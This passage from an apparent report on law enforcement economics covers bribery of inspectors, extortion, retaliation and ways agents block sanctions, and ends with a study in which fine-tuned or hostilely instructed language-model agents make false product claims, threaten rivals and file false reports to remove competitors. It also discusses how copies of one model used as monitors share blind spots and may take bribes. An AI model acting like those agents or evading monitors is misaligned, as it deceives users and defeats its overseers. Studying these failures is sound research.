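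An enforcer may also value a job for the bribes it will bring. Olken describes a study of an Indian employment programme in which officials stole less from one type of project when another type became more lucrative to steal from, because they had more to lose if caught. Similarly, police might take fewer bribes today to protect a larger income from bribes later, although Becker and Stigler did not want restraint of this kind.

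### A reward for each report

An enforcer who is rewarded for reporting a violator gives up that reward by taking a bribe. Polinsky and Shavell show that bribery stops when the reward, plus the penalties both parties expect to pay for bribery, is at least as large as the fine. At that point the violator cannot offer enough to make the enforcer's silence worthwhile.

They add rewards and penalties to their example of a $10,000 fine. If the authority discovers a bribe, each party pays $10,000. An enforcer caught framing someone pays the same. Under the best policy, the authority discovers 10% of bribes and 6% of framings. The two parties to a bribe together expect $2,000 in penalties, so a reward of $8,000 would end bribery. But an enforcer who frames someone would collect the reward 94% of the time and pay $10,000 the other 6%, which is profitable for any reward above $638. The table follows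 from their formulas.

| Reward | An enforcer who catches a violator | An enforcer who could frame an innocent person |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $638 | Takes a bribe | Does nothing |
| $638 to $8,000 | Takes a bribe | Extorts money |
| $8,000 to $10,638 | Reports the violator | Extorts money |
| Above $10,638 | Reports the violator | Frames the person |

No reward in the table prevents both kinds of corruption. In this example the best reward is $638, which eliminates extortion and framing but not bribery. Bribes rise from $7,000 to $7,546, and the violator also risks the penalty for bribery. The larger bribe, the risk of that penalty, and slightly more frequent detection together deter people who would gain up to $935 from the violation, compared with $539 when the authority does nothing about corruption.

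A high reward is better when enforcers are weak bargainers and have few chances to frame anybody. With λ at 0.3 instead of 0.7 and θ at 0.1 instead of 0.3, the best reward is $9,600. Violators can no longer bribe their way out, but enforcers charge innocent people $9,386 each for not framing them. The payment is so large because an enforcer who accepts it gives up the reward.

Polinsky and Shavell nevertheless conclude that the authority should not punish extortion. In this second example, suppose the penalty were high enough to stop extortion. An enforcer who could no longer extort money would carry out the threat to frame an innocent person, because framing is profitable. The innocent person would then expect to pay $9,800, which is the $10,000 fine minus $200 for the 2% chance of getting it back. A penalty too low to stop extortion would also hurt the innocent, because it would raise the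 expected cost of paying the enforcer off. In both cases complying becomes more expensive, so deterrence falls.

The conclusion applies only to extortion, and framing itself should carry the maximum penalty. It also depends on two assumptions that Polinsky and Shavell acknowledge may fail. The first is that enforcers come across chances to frame people without effort. If they have to create those chances, a penalty for extortion makes that less profitable. The second is that innocent people know which enforcers would carry out a threat to frame them. If they don't, an enforcer who would never frame anybody can bluff, and a penalty would stop the bluffers without leading to more framing. An authority might therefore reasonably punish extortion if it thinks most threats are bluffs.

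Rewards also have milder drawbacks. Several enforcers may chase the same violator, and an enforcer paid for personal catches has little reason to share information with colleagues. Enforcers who dislike uncertain income will also want higher average pay.

### Paying for effort and honesty together

Inspectors' pay has to encourage them to look for violations as well as report them, because an honest inspector who never looks is of little use. *Corruptible Law Enforcers* (Mookherjee and Png, 1995) studies an inspector who monitors a factory's pollution. It finds that raising the penalty for corruption may increase pollution.

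For example, suppose the fine for polluting is 100, the inspector receives no reward for reporting, and the two sides split the gain from a bribe equally. The inspector then earns a bribe of 50 for each violation found. If the authority introduces an expected penalty of 20 for taking a bribe, the bribe rises to 60, because the factory has to compensate the inspector for part of the risk. After the expected penalty, the inspector keeps only 40. The factory now pays more each time it is caught, but the inspector has less reason to look for pollution. If the inspector's detection rate falls by more than a sixth, polluting becomes cheaper than before.

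A reward of 30 for reporting, used instead of the penalty, would raise the bribe to 65, and the inspector would keep all of it. The inspector would then look harder but would still take bribes. *VI. Incentive Payments for Civil Servants* (2013) explains that a small increase in the reward or the penalty may only make the bribe larger. Bribery ends when the inspector's price exceeds what the factory will pay, which in this example requires the reward and the expected penalty to total at least 100. Mookherjee and Png conclude that bribes are an inefficient way to motivate inspectors and that society should eliminate bribery. But penalties alone would leave the inspector with nothing to gain from finding pollution, so the authority must also offer a reward.

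### Letting enforcers keep the fine

Becker and Stigler also considered paying enforcers the whole fine and letting private enforcers compete to catch violators. If the fine is $10,000, an enforcer who would receive all of it will not accept a smaller bribe to stay quiet, and the violator will not offer a larger one. Garoupa and Klerman's *Corruption and Private Law Enforcement* analyses what happens when the reward and the fine differ, and compares the results with English history.

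From the sixteenth century, private informers in England prosecuted many minor offences and often received half the fine. An informer who stood to earn £5 from a £10 fine could settle privately with the offender for £7, leaving both better off. The law forbade such deals, but the authorities rarely prosecuted them. Elizabeth I and James I sometimes gave one person the sole right to prosecute an offence, and these monopolists had a reputation for blackmail. Complaints against one of them, Sir Stephen Proctor, led James to imprison him in the Tower of London.

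Competition among informers helped when several people knew about an offence. Some notorious offenders refused to pay off an informer because another could still prosecute them. If only one informer knew, an offender could settle as safely as with a monopolist.

A reward for catching violators encourages violations when it outweighs the penalty. A 1744 law paid ten shillings to anyone who brought a beggar to a magistrate, while the beggar faced a few days in a house of correction. Many beggars thought the money was worth the stay, so they committed vagrancy by agreement with someone who would turn them in and share the reward.

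Matching the reward to the fine avoids both problems but makes the amount of enforcement hard to control. Becker's cheapest policy combines large fines with catching few violators, but paying large fines to enforcers attracts more of them. An enforcer with a monopoly may do too little, because effective deterrence leaves fewer violators to catch. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?* develops this point. In *The Private Enforcement of Law*, Landes and Posner argue that private enforcement is clearly better in fewer areas than Becker and Stigler believed.

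Garoupa and Klerman also describe a remedy that discouraged private prosecution. In early thirteenth-century England, crime victims could prosecute offenders themselves but received no reward, and they settled about 40% of cases. Royal judges later began sending abandoned cases to a jury, so paying off the victim no longer protected the offender. Settlements became less common, but private prosecutions also fell by more than half. Victims had lost their main way of profiting from them, and public prosecution took over.

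### Evidence and witnesses

Whether a reward encourages enforcers to frame the innocent depends on the evidence they need to prove a violation. Khalil, Lawarrée and Yun (2006), in *Allowing the lesser of two evils*, call evidence hard if nobody can manipulate it and soft if an enforcer can. A blood test for drunk driving is hard evidence, because a police officer cannot make a sober driver fail it. An officer's word that a driver ran a red light is soft evidence, yet it may be enough to convict. A reward for hard evidence of a violation makes bribes more expensive without making it profitable to accuse the innocent.

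An enforcer may be able to hide hard evidence. In one model, a supervisor checks whether an employee has worked. The supervisor cannot forge a report alone, but can forge a favourable one with the employee's help. To prevent this, the employer has to pay the supervisor for admitting that a check was inconclusive. A supervisor with proof that the employee did work can then threaten to hide it and collect that payment by reporting an inconclusive check.

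Khalil and colleagues find that the employer should never allow extortion but should sometimes allow bribery, because a bribe takes money from an employee who shirked, while extortion takes it from one who worked. The employer prevents extortion by setting the supervisor's pay so that carrying out the threat would not be worthwhile, rather than by punishing it, so the finding is consistent with Polinsky and Shavell's advice to leave extortion unpunished. An enforcer would have less power to hide evidence if the evidence also went to someone else, for example if a breath-testing device sent each reading directly to the court.

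The person who paid the bribe can also provide evidence, but usually has good reason to keep quiet when the law punishes both sides. In 2011 the economist Kaushik Basu, then an adviser to India's finance ministry, proposed asymmetric liability for what he called harassment bribes, which people pay to get something they are already entitled to, such as a licence. The payer would be immune from prosecution and would recover the money if a court convicted the official. An official who expects the payer to report the bribe has less reason to ask for one.

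*Letting the Briber Go Free* (2014), a laboratory experiment by Abbink, Dasgupta and colleagues, found that immunity for bribe payers could substantially reduce demands for bribes. It worked less well when payers gained little money from reporting or when officials could retaliate. In practice, a business that depends on the same official for next year's licence may prefer to stay quiet.

Immunity also works better against harassment than against ordinary bribery. A passenger who avoids a fine of 100 by paying an inspector 50 would be worse off reporting the bribe if that brought back the fine. To make reporting worthwhile, immunity would have to cover the missing ticket too. If inspectors then refused all bribes, passengers would pay the full fine and deterrence would recover, but if inspectors kept accepting them, passengers could ride free and get their money back.

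### An experiment with pollution auditors

The best field test of these ideas comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to change how private auditors were chosen and paid. Since 1996, plants with high pollution potential had been required to choose and pay an auditor, who visited three times a year and reported the plant's pollution to the regulator.

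Under the existing rules, dishonest auditors could lose their licence, and an audit firm could not serve the same plant for more than three years in a row. Even so, nobody trusted the reports. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, but an audit of a typical textile plant, including laboratory tests, should have cost about 40,000, so some auditors were presumably not taking all the readings they reported.

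The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly assigned about half of them to a new system with four parts:

- **Assignment:** the researchers chose each plant's auditor at random, so a plant could not shop for a lenient one.
- **Central payment:** auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a common fund instead of a fee from the plant.
- **Back-checks:** staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew that this could happen but not where.
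- **Pay for accuracy:** in the second year, the most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. Average pay stayed the same.

The researchers also sent the colleges to some of the plants still under the old system, without telling the auditors or the regulator, to measure how honest the audits there were. In those plants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed pollution below the legal limit. Many of the false readings were only just below the limit, perhaps because a very clean result would have looked suspicious. The new system cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%.

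Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time. They reported more truthfully for plants in the new system than for plants that paid them directly, so the improvement did not come simply from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones. These firms' honesty changed with their incentives, which fits the selfish agent better than the respectful one.

About six months after the last audits, pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system, and the dirtiest plants made the largest reductions. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for extreme polluters, so these plants had the most to lose from an honest report. In the same state, doubling the rate of ordinary inspections achieved less than reporting more truthfully on these plants.

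The researchers introduced the parts of the system together, so the experiment cannot show which mattered most. They report non-experimental evidence that paying auditors for accuracy helped in the second year. Higher pay alone probably did little to make auditors fear dismissal, because the raise mainly covered the cost of sampling. An auditor who began doing the work properly spent about 26,000 rupees more per audit but received only about 21,000 more.

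Duflo and colleagues argue that assignment, back-checks and the fee depend on one another. Without back-checks, a plant could bribe its assigned auditor. If plants still chose their auditors, an auditor would benefit from a reputation for leniency even with back-checks. Assignment would achieve little if the fee did not cover the cost of an honest audit. The back-checks serve the same purpose as the planted violations in Rahman's scheme, because a plant's pollution varies enough that an auditor cannot guess what the second reading will show.

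### Who controls the controllers?

The Gujarat system relied on the honesty of the engineers who did the back-checks. Polinsky and Shavell likewise assume, for simplicity, that the enforcers who detect bribery do not take bribes themselves. If those enforcers might take bribes, someone has to monitor them, and someone else has to monitor those monitors.

High wages can make this regress more expensive at each level. In the example with a bribe of 50 and a one-in-five chance of discovery, the inspector needs a wage premium of 200 to refuse. An inspector caught by a supervisor would lose both the premium and the bribe, and so would pay the supervisor up to 250 to keep quiet. At the same chance of discovery, the supervisor needs a premium of 1,000 to refuse that offer. The supervisor's own manager could then be offered up to 1,250, and would need a premium of 5,000. Organisations have fewer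 managers than inspectors, which limits the total cost, but nobody supervises whoever is at the top. The premiums rise much more slowly when detection is more reliable. If each level discovered four bribes in five, they would be 12.5, about 16 and about 20.

Boella and van der Torre (2003), in *Norm governed multiagent systems*, address this problem by delegating control. Their model has ordinary agents subject to norms, "defender agents" who must monitor violations and apply sanctions, and normative systems that issue the norms and watch the defenders. Delegation works when agents at each level take account of the level above. For example, a train inspector predicts how the railway will respond to leniency, just as a passenger predicts what the inspector will do.

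The inspector's duty to fine passengers without tickets is a procedural norm. In later work, Boella and van der Torre explain that such norms are meant to motivate agents with roles in a normative system, such as recognising violations or imposing sanctions. A selfish inspector treats a procedural norm as a selfish passenger treats the fare, and the sanction for breaking it depends on the same four steps, from observation to execution.

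In this model, the chain of enforcers ends with the normative system, which has its own goals and no agent above it. Stopping there is reasonable if the railway wants to collect its fares, but it fails if the railway's managers share the bribes, because the passengers and inspectors can predict that too.

In his 2007 Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, the economist Leonid Hurwicz argued that the regress of enforcers guarding enforcers can end if it reaches people who would enforce the rules for ethical reasons, even when they would gain by not doing so. In the terms used here, there has to be a respectful agent somewhere above the selfish ones. Not every enforcer has to be honest, but the honest ones need enough power to punish the level below, and the designer has to find them.

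Other schemes rely on somebody's self-interest. Khalil and colleagues' model has no incorruptible outside enforcer and relies instead on an employer who owns what the employee produces and so wants the work done. A scheme with competing informers needs no single person at the top, provided that enough informers know about each offence and a court will hear the case. In Rahman's model, the employer can test the monitor because the employer already knows the right answer, but the employer must still keep the promise to pay.

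### Enforcers that share a model or an owner

Not all of these solutions work for software enforcers. A program has no outside wage, and its developers may not have given it any reason to avoid being replaced. A bond could still work if the firm that runs the enforcer posts it, but the incentive then falls on the firm. If that firm also runs the agents under inspection, a fine only moves money between its own accounts, and the firm has the same reason to prefer a lenient monitor as a Gujarati plant had to prefer a lenient auditor.

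Using one model for several enforcers weakens back-checks. Suppose a monitor overlooks 30% of violations and a second monitor rechecks everything the first one passes. If the second also overlooks 30%, independently of the first, only 9% of violations escape both. But a copy of the first monitor that reads the same records may miss the same cases, so as many as 30% could escape. The two copies would also agree almost perfectly, so an accuracy bonus based on agreement would reward both even though both missed the same violations. Using a different model for the second check helps only to the extent that its mistakes differ from the first model's, which a designer can measure by testing both on planted violations.

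Copies may also respond the same way to a bribe or a persuasive message. A copy of GPT-5.6 Luna supervising the bribable leaders in Baltaji and Varshney's experiment might be just as open to bribes, though the experiment did not test this.

Hurwicz's answer either works fully or fails fully when every level runs the same model. If the model enforces norms faithfully without supervision, the first enforcer is enough. Otherwise, more levels add no agent with better motives. A designer who is unsure which case applies gains more from a supervisor with a different developer and owner than from another layer of copies.

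Hard evidence carries over more easily, since software can record every action in a log that neither the acting agent nor its monitor can alter. An outside party can then check both against the log. But whoever administers the log may be able to delete entries or switch off the recording, so the system's owner should not hold that power alone.

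## How do agents block prosecution and sanctions?

Violators can escape punishment even when the inspector is honest and well paid, by interfering with enforcement. *An Attacker Model for Normative Multi-agent Systems* (Boella and van der Torre, 2007) uses "attacker" for an agent that tries to profit from violating a norm. In this model, an attacker can block the process that would declare its act a violation, or allow the declaration but block the sanction. For example, a train passenger can block prosecution by slipping away before the inspector takes her name, or give her name and block the sanction by never paying the fine.

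Blocking a prosecution and blocking a sanction lower different probabilities in the four-step formula, but they reduce the expected sanction in the same way. An unpaid fine leaves a record, so the railway can try to collect it later and other agents can refuse to deal with the passenger. If she blocks the prosecution instead, she stays officially innocent, and the railway has no grounds to keep any of her money it already holds. Bribing the inspector is one way to stop a prosecution, but the methods below also work on honest enforcers.

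### Predicting the system's reply

In the violation game described earlier, the attacker predicts how the normative system will respond before acting. The system's ranked goals represent those of its legislators, judges and police. In this model, an obligation exists only if the system has separate goals of recognising violations and of sanctioning those it recognises, and can do both.

Boella and van der Torre's earlier version of this game covered only what each player wants. The 2007 version adds rules about the effects of actions and requires all the effects to be consistent. If an agent makes some fact true, the system can no longer take any action that would make it false. An attacker can therefore remove the system's ability to punish, as well as its motive.

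In one of their examples, the attacker targets the enforcer's motive. The example uses only letters, but it can be retold using the train. A passenger is supposed to buy a ticket and can also pull the emergency alarm. The inspector can write a fine or respond to the alarm, but not both. The railway ranks responding to alarms above recording violations, and recording violations above issuing fines. The passenger most wants to avoid the fine, then the fare, then the bother of pulling the alarm.

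| Passenger's choice | Railway's best reply | What the passenger has to put up with |
|---|---|---|
| Buys a ticket | Does nothing | The fare |
| Rides free | Records the violation and fines her | The fine |
| Rides free and pulls the alarm | Records the violation and responds to the alarm | Pulling the alarm |

The third option suits her best, and she escapes the fine even though the railway knows what she did. A larger fine would make no difference, because she never pays it. The railway could respond to the alarm and still punish her by sending a second inspector or posting the fine to her later. It could also punish false alarms.

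In the model, the system can reply only once, so a postponed fine counts as no fine. Many real authorities can impose the fine later. The attack also depends on the passenger knowing the railway's priorities. If the railway ranked fines above alarms, she would pull the alarm and still have to pay the fine.

### Escaping the sanction

Boella and van der Torre describe several other ways to make a system give up on a sanction. An agent can gain immunity, for example by winning a seat in parliament in a country that does not punish its members. It can make enforcement so burdensome that it is no longer worthwhile for the system. It can also commit a second, lesser violation, if the system has to punish that one first and then drops the heavier sanction.

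An agent can also escape a sanction by leaving and coming back under a new identity. It will do this whenever a new identity costs less than the agent would lose from the sanction, so the price of a new identity limits the agent's loss from any sanction. In the earlier four-step example, deterring a violation worth 20 required a sanction of about 79. If a new account costs 30, the violator loses at most 30, and the expected sanction is only about 7.6, which is too low to deter the violation.

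Some agents have nothing the system can take. An agent may have no money, or it may already be under a sanction and not care about another. If an operator plans to shut down a software agent after one task, the agent loses nothing from a ban the next day.

Other agents get what they want before the sanction takes effect. For example, losing access to a website may matter little to a user who has already finished downloading from it, because a ban removes only future benefits. If access is worth 2 a month and the user planned to stay for six more months, a ban takes away 12 in value. Even a certain ban would not deter that user from a download worth 20.

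### Punishing the punisher

Retaliation works earlier in the process, by making enforcers reluctant to report or punish anyone. Economists have studied it with the same public goods games they use to study second-order free-riding. In most early experiments, free-riders could not retaliate against players who punished them, because the game offered no further chance to punish and hid players' identities from one round to the next.

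In *Punishment and counter-punishment in public good games*, Nikiforakis (2008) let punished players retaliate against their punishers and found that they did so after about a quarter of punishments. These groups ended up poorer than groups that could not punish at all. An earlier working paper, *Punishment and Counter-punishment in Public Goods Games* (Nikiforakis, 2004), describes the design and gives detailed results, which may differ slightly from the published ones.

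Players in groups of four received 20 points per round and chose how many to contribute to a common project, which returned 0.4 points to every member for each point contributed. They then saw one another's contributions and could pay to assign punishment points, each of which removed a tenth of the target's income from that round. Finally, the targets learned who had punished them and could punish those players back. Each participant played ten rounds under these rules and ten without punishment.

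In fixed groups, players punished one another 91 times and retaliated against 30% of those punishments. Most retaliations were at least as heavy as the original punishment, and about two in five were heavier. When the experimenters reshuffled the groups every round, players retaliated against 25% of 136 punishments.

In the fixed groups, contributions averaged 3.5 points without punishment, 8.4 with punishment and retaliation, and 14.8 in a control session where nobody could retaliate. The gain under retaliation had faded by the last round, when players contributed only about 3 points in both fixed and reshuffled groups, compared with 12.5 and 9.3, respectively, in the control sessions.

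Players also punished less often than in an earlier experiment by Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter that used the same rules without retaliation, even though they had more free-riding to punish. Their punishments were less effective too. In Fehr and Gächter's fixed groups, 89% of punished players raised their contributions afterwards, compared with 30% in Nikiforakis's, even though the average punishment in Nikiforakis's groups was heavier. One participant assigned 77 punishment points over ten rounds without increasing cooperation in the group.

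The observed retaliation seems too mild to explain all of this. Suppose a player with an income of 24 assigns two punishment points, which costs 2. If a quarter of such punishments draw two points in return, the player loses another 1.2 on average, so punishing costs 60% more than it would without retaliation. But the players who most feared revenge probably punished nobody, so the observed rate of retaliation leaves them out.

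### What happens when players cannot identify their punishers?

Denant-Boemont, Masclet and Noussair (2007), in *Punishment, counterpunishment and sanction enforcement in a social dilemma experiment*, varied what players knew about who had punished whom. In Rennes, 120 students played 20 periods in fixed groups of four, with the same endowment and returns. Some groups had one round of punishment per period, some had a second round after learning something about the first, and some had five rounds. The table shows the average contribution, out of 20, and the average number of points a player assigned per period.

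| What players learned before punishing again | Contribution | Points in first round | Points in all rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further punishment possible | 15.5 | 1.51 | 1.51 |
| Who punished the others, but not who punished them | 16.2 | 0.65 | 1.02 |
| Only who punished them | 7.2 | 0.73 | 1.11 |
| Who punished everybody | 10.6 | 0.46 | 1.03 |
| Who punished everybody, over five rounds | 9.9 | 1.62 | 4.11 |

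Players contributed less than half as much when they knew only who had punished them as when they knew only who had punished the others. Retaliation also discouraged later enforcement. In the groups where players knew only their own punishers, those who received more punishment points in the second round of punishment assigned fewer in the next period.

When players could see how others had been punishing, they also punished people who had failed to punish free-riders, much as Axelrod's metanorm requires. The benefit was smaller than the harm from revenge. Contributions were only slightly higher than with a single round of punishment, and the difference was not statistically significant. With full information, contributions fell by about five points, though this drop was only borderline significant.

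Five rounds of punishment left players worse off than if nobody had contributed or punished. In one period, a player who had contributed 12 points assigned five punishment points to a player who had contributed nothing. The free-rider answered with one point, the contributor with three more, the free-rider with two, and the contributor with two. Some players also seem to have saved their punishments for the last round, when nobody could retaliate.

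Hiding punishers' identities only partly protected them. Players who did not know who had punished them still tended to target people who had punished others heavily, apparently guessing that those people had punished them too.

Punishing enforcers can help if it targets those who misuse punishment. Denant-Boemont and colleagues describe experiments by Cinyabuguma, Page and Putterman in which players could see whether others tended to punish high or low contributors, but not whom they had punished, so personal revenge was impossible. Players mostly punished those who had been targeting high contributors, and contributions and earnings both rose.

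Hopfensitz and Reuben (2005) found that anger leads people to punish free-riders but also leads the punished to retaliate. Punishment deterred free-riding effectively only when people also felt social emotions such as guilt, which restrained retaliation and made the punished more cooperative afterwards. A selfish software agent feels neither anger nor guilt, so it would retaliate only if it expected to gain, for instance by deterring others from reporting it in future.

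These experiments involve small groups of equals, and an inspector backed by an employer is harder to intimidate. But Nicklisch and Wolff (2010) argue that most everyday situations allow punishment to go back and forth. Engelmann and Nikiforakis cite evolutionary models suggesting that, even in the long run, peer punishment is less likely to raise a group's earnings when its members have many ways to punish one another.

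### Taking a deposit in advance

If the system holds an agent's money before the agent acts, the agent cannot escape the sanction by refusing to pay, spending the money or leaving. Suppose a violation is worth *G*, the system declares it a violation with probability *p*, and the violator then loses a deposit *D* and owes a further fine *F*. The violator manages to block a fraction β of fines but cannot block the loss of the deposit. A selfish agent complies when

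*p* × (*D* + (1 − β) × *F*) > *G*

With *G* = 20, *p* = 0.5 and *F* = 30, the deposit must exceed 40 − 30 × (1 − β).

| Share of fines blocked | Deposit must exceed |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10 |
| 20% | 16 |
| 40% | 22 |
| 100% | 40 |

These figures are for agents that all have the same chance of blocking a fine. If 40% of agents can always block it and the rest never can, a deposit just above 22 costs the blockers only about 11 on average, so they violate the norm. A designer who cannot tell the two groups apart has to demand a deposit of more than 40 from everyone.

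A deposit is much less effective at deterring agents that block the prosecution, because the system has to return the money if it never declares a violation. If agents who can block 40% of fines also halve the chance of a declaration from 0.5 to 0.25, the deposit needed to deter them rises from 22 to 62.

The deposit must also be larger if an agent can commit several violations before the system rules on any of them. Three violations gain the agent 60 and carry an 87.5% chance of at least one adverse ruling. With no further fine, the deposit must then exceed about 69, compared with 40 for a single violation. The system could instead limit how much an agent can do while a ruling is pending.

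Honest agents bear much of the cost of deposits. At 5% interest, tying up 40 for a year costs each of them 2, and agents without the money cannot take part. The holder may also be tempted to invent violations to keep the deposits, as an employer might with the entry fees that Becker and Stigler proposed.

### Other defences and their costs

A system can impose some sanctions without the violator's cooperation, such as lowering its reputation score, withdrawing its permissions or expelling it. But these sanctions only affect things that the system controls, and they do not compensate victims. They can also take effect before a wrongly accused agent can object. *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues) lists justified exceptions and civil disobedience among the types of intentional violation. If nobody can stop a sanction, it also applies to agents that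 break norms for these reasons.

Persistent identities make a bad record harder to escape. A system can check who is behind each account, charge for new accounts, or limit newcomers' privileges until they have behaved well for a while. But these fees and limits burden every honest newcomer, and identity checks reduce privacy. Persistent identities can also help a violator find the agent that reported it. In both retaliation experiments, players received new labels every period, so they could not target a particular person across periods.

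For AI agents, the operator's identity probably matters most. An operator whose agent has been expelled can start another copy under a new account, and if it already runs ten copies, expelling one leaves nine. Making the operator liable, much like Polinsky and Shavell's suggestion of fining the principal, means there are assets that can be seized. Liability gives the operator a reason to supervise its agents, but also to hide what they do. The operator could also run them through a subsidiary with no assets, so the system might still need to require a deposit.

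Anonymous reporting protects enforcers from revenge, but the players in Rennes still tried to guess who had punished them. Guessing is easy when only one agent could have witnessed the violation. Anonymity also makes the evidence harder for the accused to challenge and shields agents that make false reports to get rid of rivals.

A system can also give several independent enforcers the power to act. If a violator can block each of three enforcers 40% of the time, and the attempts are independent, it blocks all three only 6.4% of the time. However, the system has to run three enforcers and needs a rule against punishing the same violation more than once. The calculation also assumes that the violator has to block each enforcer separately, but a violator that takes a new identity could evade all three at once.

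### Who may sanction, and did it happen?

Designers of electronic institutions, software environments where agents interact under explicit rules, must specify who can impose each sanction. *Specifying and Enforcing Norms in Artificial Institutions* (Fornara and Colombetti, 2008) separates the power to sanction from the duty to do so. It also distinguishes what a violator must do, such as pay a fine, from what an enforcer may do to the violator, such as lower its reputation.

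They illustrate this with a Dutch auction, in which the auctioneer keeps lowering the price until someone accepts it. If nobody accepts within a set time, the auctioneer must announce a lower price by a deadline. If the auctioneer misses the deadline, the software records a violation and gains the power to announce the price itself and to lower the auctioneer's public reputation. The auctioneer also owes a fine. Paying it on time changes the record from "violated" to "extinguished", and failing to pay changes it to "irrecoverable". The auction can continue whether or not the auctioneer pays.

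This record covers only the violator's part. It stays the same whether or not an enforcer uses its power, because Fornara and Colombetti do not hold the violator responsible for an enforcer's inaction. But the institution cancels an enforcer's authorisation once the enforcer acts, so an open authorisation means the sanction is still outstanding.

A designer who wants more certainty can add a norm that obliges the enforcer to act, but the enforcer can violate that norm too. Fornara and Colombetti end this chain of enforcers with the software that runs the institution, which they treat as a special agent that can only follow rules fixed in advance. This is in effect preventive control of the last enforcer, and they note that it guarantees punishment only if the software does not fail.

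Yan and colleagues assign the duty of applying a sanction to a named agent. Their programming language for norms, NPL(s), has separate rules for sanctions. In their example, an agent, Alice, has three seconds to achieve a goal. If she fails and is not in an emergency, the program creates a fine, and another agent, Bob, has two seconds to apply it. If Bob fails, the program creates a second sanction that removes him from the system.

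The NPL(s) interpreter only works out which sanctions are due, and something else has to carry them out. In the example, Yan and colleagues assume that the environment can remove Bob. They also apply the language to a model of a yoghurt factory. If a valve there lets out the wrong amount of liquid, the agent in charge of the filling station can order the valve's agent to correct its estimate of the flow or start a cleaning cycle. Both sanctions depend on the valve's agent following the order, and Yan and colleagues assume that it does. After five violations in a row, the agent that runs the plant can stop sending orders to that filling station, which doesn't require the valve's agent to cooperate.

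Whether Alice can block a fine without consequence also depends on how the program defines Bob's duty to apply it. If Bob only has to issue the fine, Alice can refuse to pay and the program will still treat his duty as done. A designer could instead require that the money leave Alice's account within two seconds. The program would then detect a blocked payment, but it would remove Bob for it, so Alice could get rid of an honest enforcer by refusing to pay.

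## What happens when AI agents misuse a reporting system?

Fear of retaliation can keep honest agents from reporting violations. Dishonest agents may report competitors that did nothing wrong, because they benefit if those competitors are removed. Platforms for AI agents are likely to face both problems, since an operator that cannot inspect every action may ask the agents to report one another. Yaowen Ye and Jacob Steinhardt simulated this arrangement in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* and compared five rules for handling the reports.

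### Three simulated settings

In each setting, language models competed for rewards over 15 rounds and could report any other agent, giving a reason. Half the agents were of a compliant kind and half were not. An agent that the system removed earned nothing in the remaining rounds. Ye and Steinhardt ran the main experiments with eight random seeds.

In the marketing setting, 16 to 64 agents each advertise a product on social media. Every round, 64 simulated users look at all the posts, and each votes for one or abstains. An agent's reward is the number of votes it receives. In the chatbot setting, agents compete in pairs. Both agents in a pair answer the same request, five simulated users vote on the answers, and the winner receives a reward of 1. The norms, adapted from Meta and OpenAI policies, forbid conduct including deceptive product claims and help with illegal activity.

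In the fishery, 4 to 20 agents share a lake that holds 3,000 fish, and each can catch up to 100 per round. The stock regrows between rounds, but if fewer than 100 fish are left after a round's catch, the fishery closes for everyone. Under the simulation's growth formula, the lake never regains more than 225 fish in a round. Twenty agents could therefore catch about 11 each indefinitely, but if they all caught 100, the fishery would close in the second round of fishing. The norms require agents to fish sustainably and be honest about their catches.

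In some runs, Ye and Steinhardt made agents non-compliant by fine-tuning copies of a language model, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B, on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to the three settings. They gave the compliant agents in those runs the same amount of extra training on good advice and secure code, so extra training alone could not explain a difference between the two groups. In other runs, they gave the non-compliant agents hostile instructions at one of three strengths. The mildest told the agents to win at any cost, the next hinted that they could use the enforcement system to remove rivals, and the strongest told them to remove rivals by filing reports.

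### False reports against competitors

The fine-tuned agents broke the norms much more often than the compliant agents, although both groups had instructions to follow the norms. Their violations included invented product claims and fake endorsements. In the marketing and chatbot settings, they also filed mostly false reports, although their training had not covered false reporting. Some wrote in their reasoning that they were reporting an agent because it sold a competing product. A few threatened rivals or asked other agents to report a third agent.

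The simplest rule removes every agent that anyone reports. In those two settings, compliant agents disappeared nearly as fast as violators under this rule, so a selfish agent had little reason to comply.

An agent can gain from a false report in the marketing setting because competitors are interchangeable. With 32 agents sharing 64 votes, each gets 2 on average. Removing one agent raises the average for the other 31 to about 2.06, whether or not the removed agent had complied. The gain is small, but agents lose nothing by filing a report.

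When agents share a fishery, removing one that catches 90 fish a round leaves far more for the others than removing one that catches 10. The heavy fishers were also the violators, so even a selfish agent had a reason to report accurately, and the fine-tuned agents mostly did. The simplest rule worked much better in the fishery.

The fishery did not protect against agents with hostile instructions. Even those told only to win filed false reports far more often than the fine-tuned agents did, and within three rounds most of the agents were gone. A system that gives agents an incentive to report accurately is therefore safe only if they respond to that incentive.

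Ye and Steinhardt counted a report as false if another language model, GPT-5 mini, had found no violation by the target, so some of those reports may have been accurate. A more expensive judge agreed with GPT-5 mini on 81% to 89% of agents but found more violators. In the chatbot setting, it found violations by 110 of the 389 agents that GPT-5 mini had cleared. The agents' written reasoning about rivals is better evidence of deliberate misuse, and only the fine-tuned non-compliant agents explicitly reasoned about using reports to eliminate competitors.

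The amount of reporting in the chatbot setting also partly reflects the instructions. Agents rarely thought about reporting anyone in early trials, so Ye and Steinhardt added a reminder for both compliant and non-compliant agents to consider their place on the leaderboard and whether their last opponent had broken a norm.

In the marketing setting, agents fine-tuned on 20,000 bad examples filed more false reports than agents fine-tuned on 10,000. The number of competitors made no clear difference, possibly because a false report benefits the reporting agent in a group of any size, or because the models did not adjust their strategy. Ye and Steinhardt repeated the experiment under the simplest rule with a second model, GPT-OSS-120B, and found the same pattern in all three settings. No independent group seems to have replicated the work yet.

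### Five rules for handling a report

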